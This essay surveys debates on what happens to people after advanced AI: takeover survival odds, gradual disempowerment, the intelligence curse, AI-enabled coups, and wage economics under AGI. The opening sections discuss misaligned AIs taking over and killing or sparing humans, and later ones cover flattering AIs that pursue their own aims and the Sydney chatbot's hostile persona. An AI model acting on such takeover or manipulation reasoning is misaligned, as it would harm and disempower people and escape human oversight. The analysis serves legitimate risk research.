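Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space, so even a very weak wish to keep people alive might be enough to save them from industrial expansion. The AIs might have such a wish themselves, or they might expect someone else, such as aliens they met later, to reward them for sparing people. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motivation at about 85 per cent, and the chance that it would not be enough at about 20 per cent. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motivation exists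 and is enough.

A slight preference for keeping people alive might not be enough if the AIs were impatient, if they were racing one another, or if they never acted on such a minor priority. It would also do little to prevent deaths from the other two causes. An AI that had to kill millions of people to win would hardly give up because it slightly preferred them alive.

In a forum discussion of the *Notes*, a critic objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer humanity alive to dead, but prefer an extra galaxy to keeping humanity alive. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to actually give up the small amount of resources required, and that most people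 would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His estimate depends heavily on AIs having this kind of concern, and nobody can yet check whether they would. He later became somewhat more pessimistic, putting the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 per cent.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued in an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. He guessed that killing them would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or avoiding harm to strangers. Even so, he put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. He was most worried about war between AIs,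 where a delay of a few days to spare people could decide which side wins, even though it would matter very little over the life of a civilisation. An AI that is still fighting may therefore have more to lose by sparing people than one that is securely in power.

John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt in 2026, expects an outcome closer to all or nothing. He thinks people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, and that the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. He argues that once hospitals, power grids and armies had collapsed, little would be left to stop the killing partway. He compares this with fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board.

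Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives, powerless and in zoo-like conditions. He gives 8 per cent to outcomes in which AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to those in which it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures cover all futures, including those in which AI never takes over, so they are not directly comparable with Greenblatt's. If AI takes over, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die. He does not give a separate probability for a surviving remnant.

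### Useful people and people an AI prefers to keep

An AI that kept people because it needed their work would have to keep enough of them healthy enough to do it. This dependence would support the scenario's second claim, that AI still needs human workers, but count against the third, that those workers have no leverage. The AI would lose this reason for keeping people once machines could do the work well enough.

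An AI that merely preferred people to be alive could keep them long after that, as some people still keep horses because they like them. But it would not have to keep them all, or leave them where they were. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a weak preference might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and keep them as software. Their survival would support part of the fourth claim, that whoever is in control keeps people alive, though an AI with nothing to fear from them might not control them closely. They would not be maintainers, and their survival would not be evidence that AI needed human work.

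For the full scenario to happen, an AI would need a reason to keep maintainers and, at the same time, a reason to keep a much larger group whose work is not useful. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might kill fewer people during a transitional period in order to keep its human allies. This could connect the two groups, because workers might refuse to help an AI that was killing their families and neighbours. But it would protect the larger group only while the AI needed the maintainers. After that, the former maintainers, like everyone else, would survive only if the AI had some other reason to keep them.

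## The case that people lose power because they are no longer needed

People could end up powerless without anyone planning it, and without an AI attacking them or seizing a government. Several writers argue that governments and companies have treated ordinary people fairly well partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes, fight and obey. If AI could meet those needs instead, the same institutions might keep running, and even grow richer, while taking less and less notice of what people wanted.

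### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It describes two ways in which people keep large institutions working in their interest. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. They also do it without intending to, because institutions run on human work and thought and cannot function unless people do. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second way matters more, at least for governments, and think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

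Their example is a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one, although the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it have never heard of them. The suppliers do it for money, which the customer has mainly because someone pays for the customer's own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. If AI replaced the workers, most customers would by default stop receiving money.

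Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that regimes have confiscated property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But those regimes still depended on people, who therefore kept some influence over them, and a regime that could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. That limit would disappear if a regime could run without people.

### Economy, culture and state

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complicated work. A calculator does the sum, but someone has to know which sum to do, and AI might do both. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision could then lose business to competitors that did not. Companies can also run as many copies of a trained AI as their computers allow, whereas a human expert takes years to train. And once companies and students expect AI to take over a skill, they have less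 reason to teach or learn it, so people may become less useful even before AI can do the work.

As this went on, strikes would lose their force. An industry that people refused to work for on moral grounds could use AI instead. Machines would also make more of the decisions about what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process in which companies replace human managers because keeping them is a commercial disadvantage, then need more AI to keep up with the decisions AI is already making. Eventually, people lose the skills they would need to take charge again.

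The argument about culture is less familiar. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and practices as spreading from person to person and competing with one another. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but if it ruins its believers, their community tends to lose out to others and the ideology disappears with it. AI systems that could invent, spread and act on ideas would remove this protection, because an ideology could then flourish even if it was disastrous for every human.

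Their small early example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 began to display an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make unrelated models behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

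The argument about the state is that governments rely on citizens for money, force and administration. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public schooling and wider political rights partly to the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A government that taxed AI companies instead would need its citizens less, as some oil-exporting governments already do.

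Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army. Those people can refuse to fire on a crowd, and because they have families, the government cannot mistreat the wider population too badly. Autonomous weapons would not have these ties, and automated surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew.

Officials and judges, too, use discretion when they apply the law. If AI drafted and interpreted the law, the law could become too complicated for anyone to use or challenge without more AI. Elections could continue and politicians could still approve legislation, but AI would write it, advise them to pass it and be responsible for carrying it out.

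### How the losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let institutions restrain each other can also do harm. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but companies can use their money to influence both, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies that profited from replacing people could do the same, and the more they earned, the more influence they could buy.

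Some remedies might only move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to pay everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the government for income, and it no longer depends on them for revenue. This shifts economic influence from the people to the state. Similarly, a government with enough power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture could also use that power to control what they say.

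How much leverage a government gained would depend on the details. It could threaten to cut off people's income much more easily if an official could cancel it than if courts protected it. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that depending on AI need not lead to disempowerment. Even people who had almost no say for ten years might then win it back.

The loss would be permanent only if the reinforcing effects blocked every way for people to regain power. Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen but do not measure how strong the effects are. They suggest measures researchers could track, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation.

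### Rich, poor or farmed

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be wealthy, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. They live on investments or government payments while AI makes most of the decisions, and a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. They may enjoy low crime and efficient public services but be unable to change how they are governed.

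In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that is rich overall. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and businesses might stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on because serving AI would be more profitable. People might still have plenty of entertainment even if they didn't have enough to eat, because goods that mainly require thought could remain cheap.

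At this extreme, Kulveit and colleagues compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". This closely resembles the subordinate population in the managed-role scenario. But a farmer feeds cattle to sell milk or meat, and the people in this argument produce nothing the economy needs. They would have to live on whatever property, legal rights or goodwill had survived, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could end in human extinction.

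The argument also has no role for human maintainers, because it assumes that machines become more competitive than people in almost every role and that the share of income going to human labour falls towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as automation advances, then collapse shortly before it is complete, so the last workers might do well for a time.

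Skilled maintainers and a controlled population could exist together if most people's work became worthless well before the maintainers' did. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with oil money can use it to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. Whoever ruled an AI economy could likewise pay its maintainers generously and ignore everyone else. This would produce a skilled minority and a powerless majority, as in the managed-role scenario, but the maintainers would be a favoured class with bargaining power, much like the engineers in *Player Piano*.

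### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They observe that some states rich in natural resources neglect their citizens because their wealth does not come from taxing people's work, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think AGI would put powerful states and companies everywhere in a similar position.

They expect the change to begin in offices, with what they call pyramid replacement. They imagine an AI that does a junior analyst's job better than the analyst for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the company pays now. At first, most companies would not dismiss anyone, but would hire fewer graduates, then none. When a recession or a bad quarter gave them an excuse, they would lay off the remaining junior staff. Better AI would then replace managers until only the top executives were left,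 and a few boards might decide to do without them too.

Drago and Laine call that last step their most speculative and accept that regulation, trade unions or cautious managers could slow the whole process. They limit the analysis to white-collar companies, partly because robotics looks further away than AGI.

One of their chapters adapts an earlier essay by Laine, which asks why states are ever nice to people. Laine gives three reasons. Since the Enlightenment, more people have come to believe that individuals matter. States have also become rich enough to help the poor, which would have bankrupted most pre-industrial societies. Finally, helping people has been in the state's interest. To be strong, an industrial country needs educated workers, prosperous customers and scientists who are free to follow their ideas. A feudal lord did better by taking as much as he could from illiterate peasants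 and spending it on war.

AI that replaced nearly all mental and physical labour would remove the third reason. A ruler whose revenue came from data centres, for example, would earn just as much if the schools deteriorated. Citizens could no longer promise that investing in them would make the country stronger in ten years, and a general strike would not stop production. Spending on pensions and hospitals would also put the ruler at a disadvantage against any rival state that spent the same amount on AI.

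Each of these changes gives rulers less reason to look after people, but none forces them to neglect anyone. The other two reasons would remain, and AI would strengthen the second, since a very rich state could support its whole population at little cost. Laine's best case is a society like Norway, where oil wealth benefits everyone, only much richer, more unequal and more static. In a worse case, a few AI trillionaires become a hereditary ruling class. In the worst, states and companies gradually put AI power ahead of human welfare until humanity dies out.

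Laine is less worried about poverty than about a society in which nobody can rise. At present, people with money have to find and win over people with talent, which is difficult. Blue Origin, a space company, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but fell far behind. With AI, anyone who could pay for enough computers could run many copies of the best engineer. Talented people without capital would lose their usual route to wealth and influence, and a person's position might depend on what their family had owned before AGI.

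The incentive Laine describes leads to neglect rather than forced labour. A feudal lord had reason to control his peasants because their work fed him. A ruler with labour-replacing AI has nothing to gain from people's work, and would need some other reason to watch and confine them, such as fear of a revolt. The intelligence curse therefore supports the idea that people would lose power, but not that their rulers would manage them closely.

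### Ruling without soldiers or officials

In the arguments so far, people lose power as a side effect of competition. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers people who set out to take it. Anyone who wants to seize a country, or hold on to it afterwards, has always needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and any of them might refuse. AI that could do their jobs would let a small group take or hold power without them.

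Kulveit and colleagues describe the same attraction for an existing government. AI officials, if the government could control them, would not build their own power bases or defy orders on grounds of conscience. Laine, however, is unsure whether AI armies would make coups easier. Fewer people would have to agree to an order, but software might also set stricter limits than custom does now on who could give one.

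A ruler who no longer needed soldiers or officials might still need the maintainers in the managed-role scenario, such as people who repair drones. These repairers could refuse to work, as soldiers can refuse to fight, but they would be in a weaker position than strikers who face a human army, because machines sent against them would not change sides as sympathetic conscripts might. An automated army could therefore make it possible to rule by force over workers who are still needed. Neither the intelligence curse nor gradual disempowerment explains this possibility.

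### Would trustworthy AI prevent this?

Many critics doubt that people would lose power this way if their AI systems were aligned, meaning that the systems reliably did what their users or developers intended. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a critic of the paper, argues that the most convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in charge.

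The critic asks how the process could disempower the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the largest AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people in all. If alignment had been solved, they would have truthful AI advisers, far more intelligent than any person, to warn them before they lost control. They could probably agree to stop, because the stakes would be high and few people would have to agree. The critic guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic also worries more about AI-enabled coups than about the slow concentration of power that the intelligence curse describes, because coups would leave power with fewer people.

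Kulveit replied that this overestimates how much leaders control. An AI that works for a government might serve the institution rather than its leader. The British government still does many things in the name of the King, who decides very little. Similarly, a president might one day merely approve whatever the government's AI had decided. If the AI served the president personally instead, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens would resist.

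The critic asked why leaders who saw this coming would not change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Another participant objected to the royal comparison because British kings noticed they were losing power, and the process looked more like a takeover than a gradual loss of influence. Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier kings.

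A second exchange was about culture. The critic thinks that people would still decide which culture succeeded, because they would own the wealth and pay for what they liked. If AI-made culture harmed some people, others would see them doing badly and copy those who were doing well. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. Anonymous social media accounts with hardly any money can already influence the opinions of extremely rich people. The critic pointed out that people would still own the AIs that produced the culture. But an owner who wants clicks may not care how that culture affects people.

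The critic also tried to make the strongest case for the thesis, imagining about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their AIs are slightly misaligned but are not trying to seize power. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies stop selling models that give unwelcome warnings. Governments prefer advice that justifies whatever they are doing to compete. People adopt beliefs that excuse the results, for example that AI has as much right to the future as they do. Eventually anyone who wants to keep up has to use AIs that spend over 99 per cent of the resources they control on their own aims. The critic found this scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

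The outcome of this argument does not matter much for the managed-role scenario. That scenario allows for a human elite, so the critic's alternative, in which a few people keep power and everyone else loses it, is one of its two versions. The objection is much stronger against the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered.

Loyal AI advisers would also help ordinary people less than presidents. An adviser might explain to a redundant clerk how she was losing her influence, but it could not give her anything to bargain with. The adviser would be useful if she still had a vote that counted, or if it helped her organise with others in time. Even then, the government might have more and better advisers than she did.

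### What the argument takes for granted

The thesis requires AI progress to continue until machines can replace people in most roles, though it does not require a sudden leap in ability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress, often without saying so. If AI became excellent at office work and then stalled, institutions would still need many people, who would keep some of their leverage.

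Kulveit and colleagues also assume, with little argument, that today's institutions broadly produce what people want. A sceptic could reply that governments already often ignore the majority, even though they still need its work and taxes. If so, being needed protects people less than the thesis implies, and they would lose less if they were no longer needed. But people who already had little influence would also be less able to defend what they had left.

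Finally, the argument needs an explanation of how AI systems, rather than their owners, would come to control most of the wealth. The critic sees no competitive pressure for AIs to own property, because an investor can let an AI trade unsupervised and still keep the profits. Income that no longer went to workers would therefore go to human owners by default. Kulveit responded that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another commenter, answering on his behalf, added that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner in the same position may starve. That explains why owners who cannot work would be vulnerable, but not why AIs would end up with the money.

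### Could voters stop it early?

The critic argues that coups and AI takeovers are the more urgent worry, because a slow loss of power should give people time to react. A coup may succeed before anyone can organise against it, but if people lost influence over decades, they would see how it was happening and could use AI to help them respond. They would also have a very strong incentive to act if everyone stood to lose.

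The weakness of this reply is that people would be losing the means to respond at the same time. Strikes and tax revolts work best while a government still needs workers and taxpayers, which may be before most voters see any problem. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and argues that legislators should pass it while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens. Laine similarly wants people to secure the state's goodwill while they still have leverage over it.

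Ordinary safeguards might only delay people's loss of power, according to a formal model in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026). The model simulates a government whose AI systems draw attention to dramatic events. The government keeps spending its money and experts on the latest crisis, so it gets worse at noticing slow problems. Human judgement then looks like an expensive delay, and the government hands over more decisions to AI. With less practice, its people become less able to question those decisions. Once their ability falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than the government is willing to pay.

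Without safeguards, the simulated government falls below that level in 15 to 20 years. Sahoo adds procedures for contesting AI decisions and rules that reserve some attention for the most important problems. With these safeguards, the government still falls below that level, but only after 25 to 35 years. No government has been run by AGI, so Sahoo has to assume how quickly human abilities would fade and recover, and the dates depend on those assumptions. The model is therefore stronger evidence that safeguards could fail for the reason Sahoo gives than it is for any particular date.

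Sahoo proposes making government less efficient on purpose. Long-term planning bodies would have budgets protected from crises, and people would have to deliberate over some major decisions even if AI could make them faster, because people lose the ability to govern when they don't use it. Drago and Laine would rather reduce the dangers that encourage governments to centralise control, give everyone AI that works for them, and make institutions more democratic.

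The main obstacle to all these measures is competition between countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies could be those whose citizens had the least influence. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping people from losing power.

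The time available would depend partly on robots. If machines learned to do physical work soon after office work, the economy might need many voters for only a few more years. If robots took decades longer, governments would still need the workers who kept the power stations running, and those workers could press for protections that covered everyone. They might instead accept high pay for themselves and do nothing for the rest of the population.

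## The case that people keep their income and their say

Many economists and computer scientists think people could remain workers, owners and voters in an economy with very capable AI. People might supervise the AI, do jobs that customers want a person to do, or live on investments and public payments. If so, the scenario in which AI keeps humans as skilled maintainers and a controlled population would be at least partly wrong, though an income alone would not give anyone a say in government.

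### Supervising AI

The most reassuring forecast is that AI will not replace people on a large scale. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy greatly, but over decades, because companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology before they gain much from it. Factory owners, for example, had to redesign their buildings and production lines to get the full benefit of electric motors.

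Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Something similar happened in factories, where machines took over much of the manual labour and many workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. They think companies would keep people in control partly because badly supervised AI would make too many expensive mistakes. Governments could also require supervision.

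Under this arrangement, a technician might use AI to diagnose a faulty transformer but would decide whether to follow its advice. Davidson and Hadshar's workers with sensors and earpieces would instead follow the AI's instructions, although the two jobs might look similar from the outside.

The forecast depends on people continuing to catch important mistakes. If AI became so reliable that human supervisors mostly introduced errors, as human partners now do in chess, competition would push companies to dismiss those supervisors. Only a law, or customers who insisted on human control, would then protect their jobs.

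### Bottleneck and supplementary work

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do every valuable kind of work, including physical work, if it has enough compute. Compute here means computing power and, for physical jobs, also the energy the machines use. Its supply keeps growing but is limited at any one time, so people might keep some jobs that AI could do because the compute would be more useful elsewhere.

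Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. An economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. He suggests it may include producing food and energy, doing science, defending a country and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His suggested examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics. In a July 2025 version of the paper, he calls supplementary work "accessory" work.

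He concludes that AI will eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose only people could repair power lines, and the number of repairers stayed the same while data centres grew a thousandfold in number. Repairs would become so valuable that someone would use part of the new compute to do them. Nothing similar forces AI to take over supplementary work such as pottery, because a shortage of potters does not stop the economy from growing.

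This is nearly the reverse of the managed-role scenario. Maintaining infrastructure is one of Restrepo's bottlenecks, so machines would eventually share or take over the maintainers' job. People would be most likely to keep jobs in hotels and theatres, which the AI economy could run without.

### From multiplying to adding

Until AI can do all the bottleneck work, people and compute make each other more productive. A data centre without electricians soon produces nothing, and every new data centre makes electricians more valuable. In the simplest models, output depends on people multiplied by machines, so it falls to zero if either is missing.

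Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, and there is enough compute to use it, their contributions add up instead. An electrician who replaces a cable saves the compute a machine would have used, and that compute can produce something else. She is therefore worth the same as a small extra amount of compute. If all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's formula is:

Output = A × (compute + the compute that people's work saves)

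Here A is the output from one more unit of compute. Supplementary work that only people do adds a further amount, also limited by the cost of automating it.

The formula also determines wages. No employer would pay an electrician more for an hour than it would cost to have a machine do the same work, and in a competitive market other employers would bid her pay up to about that amount. People in supplementary jobs earn less than this limit. If it costs $30 to automate an hour of pottery but the pots made in that hour sell for $20, nobody automates it. The potter keeps her job, but she can't earn more than $20 an hour.

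### A worked example

Suppose a machine needs 10 units of compute to do an hour of an electrician's work. All dollar amounts here are adjusted for inflation. When machines first learn the job, compute is scarce and costs $10 a unit, so the electrician can earn up to $100 an hour. As companies build more data centres, the price falls to $5 and her wage to $50. In Restrepo's model, the price eventually settles above zero. If it settles at $3, her wage settles at $30.

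In an economy of 100 such workers, their work saves 1,000 units of compute an hour, so once the price has settled they earn a total of $3,000 an hour, however much compute there is.

| Compute used per hour | Output per hour | Total wages per hour | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | $6,000 | $3,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 units | $30,000 | $3,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 units | $300,000 | $3,000 | 1% |
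| 999,000 units | $3,000,000 | $3,000 | 0.1% |

Output grows 500-fold from the first row to the last, but nobody's wage changes. Almost all the new income goes to whoever owns the compute.

According to figures Restrepo gives, a human brain may perform up to about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains would perform roughly 10²⁸. He also gives an estimate that civilisation could eventually have enough compute for 10⁵⁴ operations a second. That estimate is very speculative, but labour's share of income would be close to zero long before compute reached that level.

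The paper's title comes from this result. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today. In the last row of the table, output would fall by only 0.1 per cent if everyone stopped. The AI economy would be far past Cotra's parity threshold but short of supremacy, because people would still add a little to output.

### Why average wages might not fall

Workers can still earn a good income if their share of a growing economy shrinks. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. He imagines workers moving to a zone without AI, where they could produce things as people did before and earn their old wages. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output, and a competitive market would already have moved them. Workers who stay must therefore earn at least their old wages.

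This applies to workers as a group, but the electrician in the example loses $70 an hour because her old wage depended on a scarcity that has ended. Restrepo expects wages to change gradually if a lack of compute limits automation. If AI's abilities are the limit, a trade's wages could fall suddenly once machines can do the last of its tasks, while workers in other trades temporarily earn very high pay. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects wages to rise and then suddenly collapse, as they do in Kulveit and colleagues' model.

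The research organisation Epoch AI finds in *Economic impact of AI* that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the limit on the electrician's wage fell that fast, it would drop from $100 to less than $8 in a year.

But cheaper AI does not always lower real wages. If better software halved the compute needed for every task, each unit of compute would produce twice as much. The electrician's work would save half as many units, but each would be worth twice as much, so in Restrepo's model her wage would buy the same goods as before. Her real wage would fall if AI improved faster at her job than at others. Epoch AI's tests include no electrical repairs, so they provide little evidence on whether this is happening.

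### Comparative advantage

A common argument that people will still have work is that they would have a comparative advantage in some tasks even if AI were better at all of them. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than another worker would.

Suppose that in an hour an AI with a robot can write 100 reports or replace 10 cables, while a person can write 1 report or replace 2 cables. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each cable it replaces, while a person gives up only half a report.

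If the AI spends an hour replacing cables while five people write reports, they replace 10 cables and write 5 reports. If they swap jobs, they replace 10 cables and write 100 reports. Everyone can be better off if people replace the cables, even though each person is five times slower than the AI at it. For the same reason, according to *What will remain for people to do*, machines need not do every task in an economy, even if they are more productive than people at all of them.

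People in the example would have useful work, but the pay might not be enough to live on. If the AI and robot cost $100 an hour, replacing a cable by machine costs $10, so a person who replaces two an hour can earn up to $20. If the AI and robot cost $1 an hour, the same person can earn at most 20 cents. She still has a comparative advantage in cables, and an employer still gains by hiring her for 15 cents an hour.

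Comparative advantage would not reserve the work of replacing cables for people, either. As the AI economy grew, it would need more cables replaced than people could manage. Machines would then do some of this work, and the cost of using them would set the price for it.

### When wages don't cover food

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues that wages could fall below what people need to survive. He guesses the chance is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

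His argument starts from the fixed supply of land. Suppose land contributes a fifth of output. Doubling the number of workers (AIs included) and machines on the same land then raises output by only about 74 per cent. Output per worker falls by 13 per cent, and in this kind of model wages fall with it. After ten such doublings, wages are a quarter of what they were, and technology would have to become four times as productive to restore them.

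For the past two centuries, technology has improved fast enough to more than make up for this. Barnett thinks it could keep doing so for many years after AGI, but not for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, adding more AIs would lower wages.

In the past, wages could fall only so far. If they were too low to live on, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. If AIs can do every job, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. AIs could also compete with people for land, since the same field can be used to grow wheat or to generate power for computers.

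Steven Byrnes, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), explains why economists can reach opposite conclusions about wages. One principle is that when there are more workers, people find more useful work for them, which suggests that AI labour will stay valuable, and human labour with it. Another is that manufacturers learn to make a popular product more cheaply, which suggests that chips, electricity and robots will become cheap and lower wages. The price of AI labour depends on whether new uses for it appear faster than new factories to make the chips and robots it needs.

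Byrnes guesses that running an AGI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour. This estimate covers computing and electricity but not a robot, so office wages could fall to this level well before electricians' wages do. He also expects AI to take over, which would make wages largely irrelevant.

The dispute depends on whether food, housing and energy become cheaper along with labour. If they do, a very low wage might still buy a decent life. Restrepo says his guarantee about wages holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land is scarce too, the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and he adds that wages and land rents together would still rise. But someone who rents a flat and owns no land would pay the higher rents without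 receiving any of that income.

For the next few decades, the evidence favours Restrepo on this point. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income. That share is much lower than in the distant past and shows few signs of recovering, though they too expect it to rise towards 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for the distant future than for the period in which the maintainers in the managed-role scenario would live.

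### Jobs that customers want people to do

Some customers want a person to do the job even if a machine could do it just as well. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value comes partly from a human's involvement. The sector could include teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy, waiters and artists.

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas predicts that this sector will grow as AI makes other things cheap. A similar shift happened in farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2 per cent. Food became cheaper, but people could only eat so much, so they spent more on other things. Imas cites a 2021 paper estimating that over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors happened because people became richer, not because relative prices changed.

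Rich people already spend heavily on other people's attention. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Starbucks used automation to cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

Imas and his colleagues have also tested how much people value things that others cannot have. In one experiment, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some participants, chosen at random, would not be able to get it. In another, where people bid for art prints, being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 per cent but AI-generated ones by only 21 per cent. The results support Imas's view that AI makes a luxury seem less exclusive. They are weaker evidence about nursing, where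 a patient may care much more about getting well than about having something others can't get.

Restrepo suspects that AI could provide the human touch too. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. He expects people to keep some of this work because automating it would use too much compute. Imas thinks customers would pay for a person even if automation were cheap.

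Even if Imas is right about what customers want, customers need money to pay for it. Byrnes points out that if people can earn a living only by serving other people, total human wealth will shrink as they buy things made by AI. A waiter can pay a music teacher who eats at the waiter's restaurant, but each time one of them buys an AI-made phone, some of the money goes to the owner of the AI. The jobs can last only if money keeps returning to people through investments or public payments. Byrnes adds that people with such an income would be fine whether or not they had jobs.

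Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall but does not expect it to reach zero. He is more worried about poorer countries, because many of them earn income by making goods for rich countries, and machines could make those goods instead.

These jobs would not turn people into the scenario's maintainers, but some workers would be more independent than others. A music teacher with 40 pupils can lose one and still make a living, while a musician who depends on a single rich family has to keep that family happy.

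### Who would own the machines

If wages became a tiny share of income, most people would need another source. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect people to become much richer even as their wages collapse, partly through income from investments. The three run a start-up that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in this outlook.

At present, investment income would leave out many people. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and in 2022, 42 per cent owned no shares.

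Poorer Americans with any wealth often have much of it in their homes, which don't help produce chips or robots. Many of the companies that gain most from AI may also be private, in which case only their staff and large investors could own part of them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today.

In the past, owners' need for workers has limited inequality. Someone who buys more hammers needs more workers to use them, which raises wages and makes each additional hammer less profitable. If robots did the work, this would stop. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when full automation arrived, or their heirs, especially those who saved the most and invested for the longest term. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return,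 they think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel propose a high tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich. In some ways this would be easier than redistribution is now, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage them to work. But owners could move their investments abroad much faster. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, an owner who invests all new profits in a country with lower taxes needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other country. If capital earns 100 per cent, it takes a year or less. They therefore think the tax would have to be global, and that countries would find it harder to agree on one than they do today.

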